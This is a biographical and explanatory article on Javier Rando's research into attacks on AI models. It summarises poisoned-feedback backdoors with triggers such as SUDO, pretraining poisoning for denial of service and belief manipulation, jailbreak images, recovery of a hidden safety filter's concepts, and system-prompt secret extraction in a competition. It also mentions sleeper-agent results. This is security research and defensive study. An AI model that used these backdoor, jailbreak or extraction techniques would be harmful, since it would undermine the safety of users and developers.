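# Javier Rando: from Barcelona and ETH Zurich to Anthropic

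## Studies in Barcelona, Zurich and New York, 2017 to mid-2023

Javier Rando is a Spanish computer scientist who studies how language models, the systems behind chatbots, fail under attack. He joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025 while finishing a doctorate at ETH Zurich under Florian Tramèr, a specialist in machine learning security. On his homepage, Rando describes his job as identifying new kinds of threat to large language models. He wrote or co-wrote at least 24 papers between 2020 and 2025, according to csauthors.net's *Javier Rando*. He is best known for work on tampering with the text that models learn from, including the October 2025 finding that the number of malicious documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow. On the Future of Life Institute's *Javier Rando* page, he said he studies attacks because worst-case behaviour may have the largest impact on the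 world, so researchers have to look for it.

### Basic terms

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, and picks up facts such as that Paris is the capital of France. *Post-training* covers the later stages, which turn the pretrained model into a helpful assistant that refuses harmful requests, such as a request for a bomb recipe. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a form of post-training that rewards the kinds of answers people preferred. For example, a rater might read two replies to the same medical question and pick the clearer one, and training then makes the model more likely to give replies like it.

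*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its failures before others do, as when a company pays outsiders to provoke its chatbot before release. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give answers it was trained to refuse. An old example is a forbidden question framed as a scene in a play. *Prompt injection* hides instructions in text a model reads, such as a web page or email, to redirect it. Rando put a joke version on an earlier homepage, telling any language model that read the page to talk about him in the style of a drunk pirate. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, such as a photograph of a cat with invisible pixel changes that an image classifier labels as a dog.

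*Data poisoning* means placing harmful examples in a model's training data to change its behaviour, for example by editing web pages that a developer will later download. The *poisoning rate* is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, so ten bad documents in a thousand make a rate of 1 percent. Many poisoning attacks try to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen word or phrase, called the *trigger*. For example, a model might refuse harmful requests unless they contain a certain nonsense word. *Unlearning* is a defence that covers methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, not just make it refuse. If a model had no knowledge of how to grow a dangerous virus, it could not help with that even after a successful jailbreak.

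### Barcelona, 2017 to 2021

From 2017 to 2021, Rando studied for a degree in Mathematical Engineering in Data Science at Pompeu Fabra University (UPF) in Barcelona, including a year at the Technical University of Munich. He finished first in his class with a grade of 9.1 out of 10, according to the CV he published in February 2024. In 2019, on a scholarship for talented undergraduates, he worked as a research assistant to Carlos Castillo of UPF's web science group and Valerio Lorini of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

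Disaster researchers had begun to use Wikipedia as a data source, and Lorini, Saez-Trumper and colleagues (2020) wanted to know whether it covers disasters evenly. For *Uneven Coverage of Natural Disasters in Wikipedia*, they merged three international databases into a list of 1,102 floods between February 2016 and May 2019, and based their analysis on those that at least two of the databases recorded. They searched a copy of the English Wikipedia for sentences about flooding and used software to extract a country and a date from each. They counted a flood as covered if a sentence named the right country and a date during the flood or up to five days after it.

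The method found Wikipedia coverage for 68 percent of the floods in the richest group of countries and 20 percent in the poorest. The four groups in between all had rates from 20 to 33 percent. The United States and Canada, both above 80 percent, probably account for much of the jump at the top. Language explains only part of their lead, because Australia, which is also English-speaking, had a rate about half as high. By continent, coverage ranged from 11 percent in South America to 49 percent in North America. Wikipedia covered 19 percent of the floods that killed nobody and 74 percent of those that killed a hundred people or more. The method found no match for a flood in Sudan in August 2018 that left at least 23 dead and affected more than 70,000 people.

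Some of this gap may come from the tools. The authors checked matches from three months by hand, and between 67 and 89 percent were correct. The place-name software did better with famous places than with obscure ones. It assigned Greenwich to the United Kingdom but could not find a country for Poldokhtar, a town in Iran's Lorestan Province.

In 2020 Rando did a data science internship at the Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica and co-founded EXPAI, a start-up where he was chief technology officer until 2023. According to Biotech Spain's *An entrepreneurial team with roots in UPF founds the first European startup*, his first partners were a fellow student, Pablo Vitoria, and two UPF lecturers, Daniel Hormigo and Carlos Soler. They were building a visual tool to help people who cannot program examine why a machine-learning model had reached a decision, for instance on a loan, and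 were still hoping for a first customer at the time. In an interview for UPF's *Our alumni*, Rando and his colleague Berta Benet recalled that Amazon had used recruiting software that passed over women. They attributed such scandals, and companies' reluctance to adopt AI, to people's inability to see what happened between the data and the prediction.

### Zurich, 2021 to 2023

Rando moved to ETH Zurich in 2021 for a master's in computer science. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that funds work on risks from AI, contributed $30,000. In 2022 he co-wrote two papers on adversarial examples, one about text and one about images. That autumn he began working on a safety system whose makers had deliberately kept its workings obscure.

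In August 2022, Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion to the public with a filter against explicit pictures. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code how the filter operated. OpenAI's CLIP model turns each finished image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places pictures and phrases with similar content close together. The filter computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and each of 17 fixed ones, which represent forbidden concepts, and blacks out the image if any similarity exceeds that concept's threshold. If an image comes close to one of three further concepts, the filter lowers the thresholds, which makes it stricter. The developers had published the embeddings but not the words they represented.

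Rando and his co-authors recovered the words much as one recovers a weak password from its scrambled form, by running a long list of candidate words through CLIP and comparing the results with the published numbers. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 concerned nudity and sex, and the three special ones described children. The list did not include violence or gore, and the filter let violent images through, including images of violence against children.

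The filter was unreliable even with sexual content. It relied on a single embedding that summarised the whole picture, so it could miss an explicit element in a crowded scene. It also raised false alarms, blocking 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump in a swimsuit but none when Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz replaced him. These tests were illustrations, too few to give an error rate, but no statistics are needed to show that the filter lacked a category for violence.

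Rando and colleagues drew their main argument from computer security, where a system's safety should not depend on keeping its parts secret. Without documentation, a company building an app on Stable Diffusion could not know that it needed its own filter for violence. They asked developers to document their safety measures, keep a public list of known failures and name a contact for people who find new ones. They added that removing sensitive material from the training data would probably achieve more than any filter on the output. They informed Stable Diffusion's developers, who replied that they had hidden the words to spare users explicit content. Rando and colleagues accepted this motive but still thought the secrecy did more harm than good. Their own success supports this view, since the secrecy left honest developers uninformed and would have delayed an attacker only briefly. The paper,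 Rando's first with Tramèr, won a best-paper award at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

Password guessing itself was the subject of one of his two master's projects. With Fernando Pérez-Cruz, who supervised it, and Briland Hitaj, he presented a language model for passwords in *PassGPT* (2023). Earlier neural guessers relied on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces imitations and a second tries to tell them from the real thing. PassGPT learned from leaked passwords to predict each character from the ones before it, so the probability of a whole password is a product:

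p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

PassGPT gives each password a probability, which a GAN does not. A strength meter can use this to warn users whose passwords are too probable. Because PassGPT builds passwords one character at a time, it can also be made to follow a given pattern. In a billion guesses, it found 41.9 percent of the passwords in a test set it had not been trained on, against 23.3 percent for the best GAN. This is 1.8 times as many, rounded up to "twice as many" in the abstract. The GAN figures came from earlier papers, so the comparison is less controlled than if the same team had run both methods.

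Later work still used language models but did not train them on passwords alone. Zou, An and Wang built the guesser in *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* on existing large models. *PassGPT+* (2026) showed experimentally that starting from a model with general language knowledge works clearly better than training from scratch, as PassGPT did.

### New York, 2022 to 2023

In July 2022 Rando began a project on truthfulness with He He, whose group at New York University studies language models. Rando worked there full-time from March to July 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on risks to humanity's future, paid $30,000 for the visit.

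The project started from a puzzle. Internet text comes without labels for true and false, yet other researchers had shown that one can read from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, with Nitish Joshi and Rando as joint first authors, proposed an explanation. Every source of text, which they call an agent, has its own beliefs and style. Agents that tend to be truthful may resemble one another in other respects too, perhaps in formality or in the facts they agree on, and such a cluster of agents is a *persona*. In their notation a persona λ generates agents θ, and each agent generates text x:

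θ ~ p(θ | λ),  x ~ p(x | θ)

A model that learns to predict x does better if it infers which cluster the writer belongs to, and it can apply that inference to topics on which its training data contains nothing by that writer. The hypothesis is testable because this inference should be possible only if truthful agents share features.

The researchers first looked for the persona inside Alpaca, an open model from Stanford, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They recorded Alpaca's activations as it processed each question, and an automatic grader marked its answer as truthful or not. Then they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the grader's mark from the activations for the question alone. The probe reached an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 65 percent, above chance but far from reliable.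 So something in the wording of a question is related to whether the answer will be truthful. The researchers thought it might be style, or a false assumption built into the question.

Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a small set of examples, had larger effects. The authors trained Alpaca on 80 percent of TruthfulQA, using either the true or the false answers as targets, and tested it on the remaining questions, which are factually unrelated to the training questions. As controls, they used ordinary questions from the collections TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

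| Fine-tuning of Alpaca | TruthfulQA, automatic grader | TruthfulQA, human graders | Second set of misconceptions, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

A fifth of the data worked as well as the full training set, which fits the idea that fine-tuning selects a persona the model already has. But Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model could improve by learning to contradict the question. They checked for this with the second set of misconceptions, 83 questions from another benchmark. On these, fine-tuning on true answers raised truthfulness by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 10 on each figure, while fine-tuning on false answers clearly lowered it. The evidence that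 truthfulness carries over to a different benchmark is therefore weaker than the rise from 39 to 74 percent suggests.

Testing the condition about shared features required control over the pretraining data, so the researchers created a synthetic dataset of equations written by named agents. Each operator had a true and a false meaning; one might truly stand for addition and falsely for subtraction, so that applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5 or 1. In one version of the data, truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80 percent of the time for every operator, and untruthful agents at most 20 percent. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no cluster of truthful agents. The researchers trained small models from scratch on each version, then prompted them for equations that combined an agent and an operator that did not appear together in the training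 data.

With a truthful cluster in the data, the model gave mostly true answers for the truthful agent and false ones for the untruthful agent. Without it there was no clear pattern, and the model gave false answers even for the most truthful of the new agents, although the training data included the true meaning of every operator. Further probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations far better than they could recover an unrelated control answer, whichever agent was writing. The model apparently computes both answers and then outputs one, which would help explain why a little fine-tuning has such a large effect.

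This is good evidence that the mechanism can arise, but weaker evidence that it is the one large models use. Joshi and colleagues point out three ways the arithmetic world differs from the setting of large models: a label identifies each agent, the two answers are equally hard to compute, and truthful agents agree on nearly everything. They also say they do not know which features define the truthful cluster. If the feature is mainly a formal style, a model could treat a formally written falsehood as true.

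In July 2023, as the New York stay ended, Rando also appeared as one of 32 authors, according to dblp's *Javier Rando*, on a survey of RLHF, by then the main method for making chatbots safe. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps: people judge a model's outputs; developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements; and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model to score well with the second. Casper and colleagues sort the problems at each step into tractable ones, which better practice could fix, and fundamental ones, which would require a method that is no longer RLHF, though they acknowledge that the distinction is not sharp.

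One of their examples shows how even careful raters can train a model to prefer worse answers. Suppose type A answers are always worth 1 and type B answers are worth 10, but raters notice B's value only 40 percent of the time and otherwise score it 0. B still averages 4 by the raters' scores, but A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, so a model that learns from comparisons will favour A. Other fundamental problems come from the limits of what people can check. Raters approve of answers that look good to them, so training rewards confident errors that they fail to notice.

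Casper and colleagues wanted developers to keep RLHF as one of several safety measures that fail in different ways. They conceded that such measures may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's problems affect machine learning in general. They also asked companies to tell the public or auditors how they choose raters, how they guard against poisoned feedback and what they have found through red-teaming.

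Their list of tractable problems included poisoned feedback, though they wrote that it was unclear how feasible such an attack would be. RLHF needs many raters, and a malicious one could plant a backdoor by preferring the harmful reply every time a certain phrase appears. Rando's other master's project, with Tramèr, studied the feasibility of this attack and became his first doctoral paper.

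## The first doctoral year at ETH Zurich: poisoned feedback and two public competitions

Rando began his doctorate in September 2023 in Florian Tramèr's Secure and Private AI (SPY) Lab at ETH Zurich. The lab designs attacks that test how badly a system can behave, in order to make it safer, according to its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Tramèr took his PhD at Stanford and spent a year at Google Brain before starting his career in Zurich. On the Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer* page, he says he studies the worst-case behaviour of language models to understand and reduce long-term threats to users' safety and privacy.

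A doctoral fellowship from the ETH AI Center supported Rando. According to Cyber Valley's *ETH AI Center Doctoral Fellowships*, fellows propose their own project and work with two supervisors from different fields, who have equal weight. This is probably why his *CV* and an early homepage list two advisers, Tramèr and Professor Mrinmaya Sachan. His later homepage lists only Tramèr, and dblp shows no paper by Rando and Sachan together up to July 2024.

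From January 2024 Rando also did contract work for OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts the company pays to test its models. OpenAI told applicants that members might contribute as little as five hours a year and would work under non-disclosure agreements. Rando has said only that he helped assess the risks of OpenAI's models and systems, so the size of his contribution is unknown.

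### A backdoor planted by a rater

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested whether a malicious rater could plant a backdoor through RLHF. In their scenario, raters also write the prompts, which are meant to tempt the model to misbehave. The attacker adds a trigger such as SUDO (the Unix command for running other commands as an administrator) to some of their prompts and marks the more harmful reply as the better one. Earlier poisoning attacks on language models had mostly targeted one subject, such as making a model speak badly of a particular film. This backdoor is universal because the trigger unlocks harmful answers on any topic.

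The poison has to survive both of RLHF's training steps. It first has to corrupt the reward model, which returns a score r for a prompt p and a reply. A successfully poisoned reward model reverses its preference when it sees the trigger:

r(p, safe reply) > r(p, harmful reply)

r(p + trigger, safe reply) < r(p + trigger, harmful reply)

In the second step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes its own replies to the same prompts. When a prompt contains the trigger, harmful replies now get the high scores, so training makes the chatbot more likely to produce them.

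Collecting new ratings would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attacker on a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. They added the trigger to a random share of the prompts and swapped the labels on the replies. Then they trained versions of Meta's open model LLaMA-2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model scored the safer reply higher. A figure below 50 percent means it scored the harmful reply higher more often.

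| Poisoning rate | 7 billion, no trigger | 7 billion, trigger | 13 billion, no trigger | 13 billion, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5 percent, were enough to reverse the reward model's preference. A developer who tested the model only on ordinary prompts would not have noticed the change. Six other triggers, including a single dollar sign, had similar effects.

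The chatbot itself was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr gave each finished chatbot 224 prompts with and without the trigger and scored its replies with a clean reward model. The backdoor appeared in both model sizes at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, about 2,100 comparisons, and grew stronger at 10 percent. One prompt asked whether to run over a person who was blocking the user's car. With the trigger added, the larger chatbot dodged the question when the poisoning rate was 4 percent and answered yes when it was 5 percent.

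The attacker has less control over the second step. A rater can label the replies used to train the reward model, but during reinforcement learning the chatbot writes the replies and the reward model scores them. For the attack to work, the chatbot must happen to write harmful replies and learn that they score well. A higher poisoning rate helps because more prompts contain the trigger and the reward model favours harmful replies by a wider margin. Rando and Tramèr also suspected that RLHF tolerates some poisoned data because it already has to handle disagreement among honest raters, though they did not test this.

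Rando and Tramèr found two ways to succeed with 3 percent of the data poisoned. One was to run the reinforcement learning over the data twice, which produced a weaker backdoor than the 5 percent attack. The other was to poison only prompts about murder, but that backdoor carried over poorly to other topics. Although reinforcement learning made the backdoor hard to plant, it also made the backdoor universal. When they used the same poisoned data only for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example replies, the trigger did not work on unseen topics even at a rate of 10 percent.

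Rando and Tramèr called the necessary rate "likely impractical". At a company with a million comparisons, the attacker would have to supply 50,000 of them. The experiment also assumed that the person who wrote a prompt judged its replies, that nobody checked the ratings and that developers reused the prompts for reinforcement learning. Anthropic had described such a procedure for its dataset, but a second rater, or a search for odd words that recur in thousands of prompts, would probably expose the attack. But a company that trains on feedback from millions of chatbot users has little control over who they are, and it cannot simply discard harmful prompts, because safety training needs them. On balance, the paper is better evidence that RLHF resists small amounts of poison than that raters pose an urgent threat. Pretraining text is easier to poison, since anyone can put up a web page, and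 Rando studied that possibility at Meta.

The paper appeared at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and won second prize in a Swiss AI safety competition. Stephen Casper, who had led the RLHF survey, joined Rando on two other papers during Rando's first doctoral year. *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues, 2023) showed that having GPT-4 adopt personalities devised by a language model raised its rate of harmful answers from 0.23 to 42.5 percent. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), by Usman Anwar, David Krueger and 36 others, set out 18 open challenges and more than 200 research questions.

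### The search for hidden triggers

If a rater planted a backdoor, the developer would need a way to find it. Open Philanthropy recommended a $25,000 grant for Rando and Tramèr to run a competition on finding such backdoors at the 2024 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML).

The organisers trained five LLaMA-2 chatbots, each with 7 billion parameters and a different trigger (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). For each chatbot, teams had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) that made its replies as harmful as possible when added to any question. The string could not contain instructions of its own. With about 32,000 tokens to choose from, there are more than 10⁶⁷ possible strings of 15 tokens.

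A clean reward model scored the replies to 2,300 questions that the organisers kept private. If qᵢ is a question and tⱼ the string a team submitted for chatbot j, then

score = Σⱼ meanᵢ r(qᵢ, reply of chatbot j to qᵢ + tⱼ)

The lowest total reward won, because harmful replies have low rewards. The five chatbots totalled 12.0 without an added string and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of 12 valid entries, from a team called TML, reached −33.4, which was 91 percent of the drop produced by the planted triggers. Krystof Mitka came second with −29.7, and a team called Cod came third with −20.4.

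Mitka recovered the trigger ILoveAppleJuice exactly and GlobalWarmingIsReal! except for the exclamation mark. On the ILoveAppleJuice chatbot, TML found a string that worked better than the planted trigger, with a reward of −7.1 compared with −5.2 for the trigger, although the two shared no tokens. A developer who found and disabled the planted trigger would therefore have left the chatbot vulnerable to another string.

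TML and Mitka both exploited a trace the poisoning had left. A language model stores an embedding for each token, and training changes the embeddings of tokens that appear unusually often. All five chatbots came from the same base model, so the tokens in one chatbot's trigger tended to have different embeddings from those in the other four. By comparing embeddings, TML cut the candidates from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the chatbots, and to 480 for the fifth. It then tried random combinations and kept those that lowered the reward. Mitka found "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" by the same comparison. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, which made the missing pieces "Global" and "ing" easy to guess.

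The method needs several models trained from the same base on different poisoned data, and a real developer would usually have only the one suspect model. The organisers had also poisoned 25 percent of the data, five times the rate that Rando and Tramèr had found sufficient, and a lower rate might be harder to detect. Cod repeatedly altered and recombined its best strings to make harmful replies more likely, without comparing models, so its lower score is probably the better guide to what a developer could do. Rando and colleagues named both the lack of comparison models and the high poisoning rate as problems for later research.

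They also wrote that grants for computing time had mattered in the competition, since two of the three winning teams depended on them. But the event had taken much time and effort, and they questioned whether such competitions advance frontier research. Rando still went on to co-author a study of a prompt-injection competition with 272,000 attempted attacks. The Oxford group OATML lists the study among its papers.

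### Guarding a secret

For the second SaTML competition, Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) put a six-character secret in a language model's system prompt and asked some teams to protect it and others to extract it. A system prompt is text with instructions for the model that comes before the user's first message. Companies that build on a language model usually give it one, and it can also contain information that users should not see. The competition is described in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, on which Edoardo Debenedetti, Rando and Daniel Paleka, who had worked with Rando on the Stable Diffusion filter, were joint first authors.

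In the first phase, teams built defences for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. A defence could add instructions to the system prompt, run a short program over the model's replies and use a language model as another filter. The organisers checked that the chatbot could still answer ordinary questions, because a chatbot could protect a secret simply by refusing every request. Of the 163 registered teams, 39 submitted a total of 72 defences, of which 44 passed.

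In the second phase, attackers could first practise without limit on copies of each defence that contained random secrets. In the scored round they faced a fixed secret and had ten guesses. A correct guess earned 1,050 points minus 50 for each chat the team had used, plus a bonus for the first few teams to succeed. Each time a team broke a defence, the defence's value to every attacker fell by 15 percent, so the hardest defences were worth the most.

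Attackers broke every defence at least once. Of their 137,063 chats, 5,461 (4 percent) ended with the correct secret. That percentage makes the defences look stronger than they were, because teams used many chats to practise and to try variations. Attackers extracted the secret in 610 of the 1,186 pairings of team and defence, just over half.

All three prize-winning defences relied on decoys, false secrets placed in the system prompt for attackers to find. The decoys stayed the same in every chat, so attackers learned to recognise them and told the model to ignore them. Filters that removed the secret from replies failed when attackers had the model describe or encode it. Some filters even helped attackers confirm a guess without using one of their ten attempts, because the chatbot could react differently when a reply contained the true secret.

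Longer conversations succeeded more often. Attackers sent at least four messages in 15 percent of the successful chats but in only 6 percent of the failed ones. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that tests with a single message underestimate the danger. This is only an association, since a team that was making progress had reason to continue. However, two of the winning teams also reported that harmless opening questions made the model more cooperative.

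The defenders had an easy task in one respect, because they knew exactly which six characters to protect. A company that wants to keep all its customers' data private, or to block all help with misinformation, cannot specify so precisely what a filter should catch. But the contest tested only prompts and filters around two models that are now old, and teams could not retrain the models or examine their internal activations. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on filters alone, but weaker evidence about defences built into the model. The organisers published the chats and defences so that others could test new methods on them.

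### Cloaks for artists

The defenders at SaTML had to settle on their methods before the attackers began, and artists who try to protect their work online have to do the same. Someone can fine-tune an image generator on a few of an artist's pictures and produce new ones in the same style. Cloaking tools such as Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth are meant to prevent this by slightly altering a picture before the artist publishes it. They use the principle of adversarial examples to protect people from a machine-learning system. Glaze and Mist alter the picture so that the generator encodes it as if it were in another style, while Anti-DreamBooth disrupts the part of the generator that learns to remove noise.

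Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested all three tools in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. One co-author was Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google DeepMind. He and Debenedetti became regular collaborators, and ML Anthology's *Debenedetti, Edoardo* lists two 2025 papers that they wrote with Rando and Tramèr.

The team chose five historical and five contemporary artists and cloaked 18 pictures by each. It then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them, either directly or after one of four treatments meant to weaken the cloak. The most successful treatment, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a picture and then has an upscaler, a model that enlarges and sharpens images, clean it up. For each of ten subjects, such as a shoe, five people recruited online compared an image based on cloaked art with one based on the uncloaked originals.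 They judged quality and style in separate studies. For each artist and each question,

success rate = judgements that favour the image from cloaked art / 50

A perfect cloak would give a rate near 0 percent, and a useless one would give 50 percent because the raters could not tell the difference.

With noisy upscaling, the median success rate was above 40 percent for each tool. The rate was about the same for historical artists (42.2 percent) and contemporary ones (43.5 percent), so the generator's earlier familiarity with famous painters does not explain the result. Glaze performed poorly even when the Glazed art was left untreated. Raters preferred 30 percent of the images based on it, whereas the tool's original evaluation implied a maximum of 10 percent. The earlier study had asked raters a different question, but Hönig and colleagues traced the gap mainly to small differences in how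 the two teams had fine-tuned the generator, which artists cannot control.

The cloaks still had some effect, since 40 percent is less than 50, and they protected some artists much better than others. Hönig and colleagues also reported that choosing the best of the four treatments for each image worked better than ordinary copying from uncloaked art. This comparison favors the attack because it sets the best of four attempts against a single one. The raters were not artists; most artists declined to take part in a study that might discredit the tools. But members of the public also buy art, and an artist can lose business if those buyers accept the imitation.

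Hönig and colleagues sent their results to the tools' makers before publication. The Glaze team thanked them and confirmed that noisy upscaling removed much of version 1's protection and some of version 2.0's. The team added that upscaling also destroys detail, especially in faces and textured or high-contrast work. It released version 2.1, which resists the attack better. After later running the researchers' own code, the team acknowledged that the code produced better images than its first attempt to reproduce the attack.

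The two sides disagreed about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze team compared its tool to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them, and said artists would update their cloaks as the tool improved. Hönig and colleagues had already argued in their paper that a new cloak cannot protect copies someone has downloaded. The comparison with virus scanners is weak on this point, because an updated scanner still protects the same computer, while the downloaded copies remain exposed. Hönig and colleagues also feared that artists who trusted the tools would publish work they might otherwise have held back. Whether cloaking does more good than harm depends on how far it deters casual copying and how much extra work artists publish because of it, and neither side measured these effects.

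Later work supported the technical finding. In 2025 another international team found critical weaknesses in Glaze and the related tool NightShade, according to the University of Cambridge. By then people had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times.

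## The Meta internship and the last papers from Zurich, mid-2024 to spring 2025

Rando spent the summer of 2024 as an intern in Meta's GenAI Safety and Trust team. His homepage, *AI Safety and Security*, marks three papers as work done at Meta. The main one followed from his first doctoral paper, on universal jailbreak backdoors. It tested whether poisoning only the pretraining text can still affect the finished chatbot.

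### Poisoned pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University, Rando and colleagues trained poisoned language models from scratch, turned them into chatbots and measured which effects remained. Zhang and Rando were joint first authors. Earlier researchers had started with pretrained models and poisoned a later stage of training, because pretraining is expensive.

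The team used the code of OLMo, an open language model, to train models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, about 5 percent of OLMo's full dataset. For post-training, they fine-tuned the models on helpful and harmless replies and then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler alternative to RLHF that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model.

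The attacker in this scenario can add documents up to a fixed share of the training data, but does not know how the developer will build or post-train the model. In the main experiments the share was 0.1 percent, or 100 million tokens. The poisoned documents imitated transcripts of chatbot conversations. The team trained separate models for four attack goals.

| Goal | Intended behaviour | Needs a trigger | Survived post-training at 0.1% |
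|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Answers with gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Context extraction | Repeats its prompt, which may be private | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreak | Complies with harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Belief manipulation | Prefers a chosen product or a false fact | No | Yes |

The denial-of-service attack worked best, making poisoned models answer up to 100 percent of prompts with gibberish when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the team could not tell the poisoned models' output from that of clean models, so a developer's ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor. Except in the smallest models, context extraction leaked more of the prompt than a handwritten attack on clean models did. Larger models were more vulnerable to context extraction, but the other attacks showed no clear relation to model size.

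Belief manipulation needs no trigger, so it can affect every user who asks about the topic. The team chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts and wrote 50 questions about each pair, using 40 for the poison and keeping 10 for the test. The attack succeeded on a question if

p(reply that favours the attacker's choice) > p(reply that favours the alternative)

Poisoned models leaned towards the attacker's choice for both products and facts. One 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas was slightly smaller than California. However, the measure compares two prepared replies, so it detects a leaning but does not show how often users would read a false claim.

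The jailbreak failed. A safety classifier found the poisoned models no less safe than clean ones. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with the "sleeper agents" experiment of Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which safety training did not remove backdoors planted by fine-tuning. The trigger did, however, often make the poisoned models answer harmful requests with incoherent text. They may have been too weak to write coherent harmful replies, so the failure is little evidence of how a stronger model would behave.

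The team repeated the denial-of-service attack with less and less poison to find the lowest rate that works. The attack still clearly survived post-training at 0.001 percent, or one token in 100,000. The team did not try the other attacks below 0.1 percent, so the lower figure applies only to denial of service, the simplest goal.

An attacker might reach these rates by editing Wikipedia, which supplies 4.3 percent of OLMo's data. Carlini and others had estimated that someone who timed their edits well could alter 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia just before a public copy was made. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the two figures and estimated that an attacker could poison up to 0.27 percent of the whole dataset. Editing on that scale would be hard to hide, but a rate of 0.001 percent would take less than a two-hundredth of the editing. The attack that needs the least poison uses gibberish,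 which filters could catch fairly easily, while false comparisons in fluent English would probably pass.

All these results are expressed as shares of a fairly small dataset, so they don't show whether an attacker needs a constant share or a constant number of documents as the training data grows. Rando took up that question later at Anthropic. The results also cover only what a chatbot writes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) extends the study of poisoning to agents, which are models that carry out actions on a computer.

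The other two Meta papers dealt with images. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) made images that led Meta's Chameleon models to give harmful answers to 72.5 percent of test prompts, though a defence trained only on text attacks cut this to 10 percent or less. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a filter for conversations that include pictures. Small changes to an image raised the share of harmful prompts that the filter passed as safe from 21 to 70 percent, but the filter was much harder to fool when it judged the chatbot's reply.

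### Does unlearning remove knowledge?

Back in Zurich, Rando supervised a study by Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024). *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* tested whether unlearning removes dangerous knowledge or only hides it better than refusal training does.

They compared two unlearning methods. RMU, then the leading method for removing dangerous knowledge, disturbs the model's internal activations when a hazardous topic comes up. NPO trains the model to be less likely to give the answers it should forget. As a baseline, they used DPO to train the same 7-billion-parameter model to refuse questions on those topics. They tested the models on 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, so guessing would score about 25 percent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

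| | Original model | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Hazardous biology, after fine-tuning on ten harmless examples | – | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| General knowledge | 58.1 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

The ten examples contained none of the hazardous material, so the model could not have learned the answers from them and must have kept the knowledge. With a thousand harmless examples, the scores recovered fully for all three methods. Other attacks recovered much of the knowledge without changing the model's weights. The paper won a prize for best technical paper at a NeurIPS workshop.

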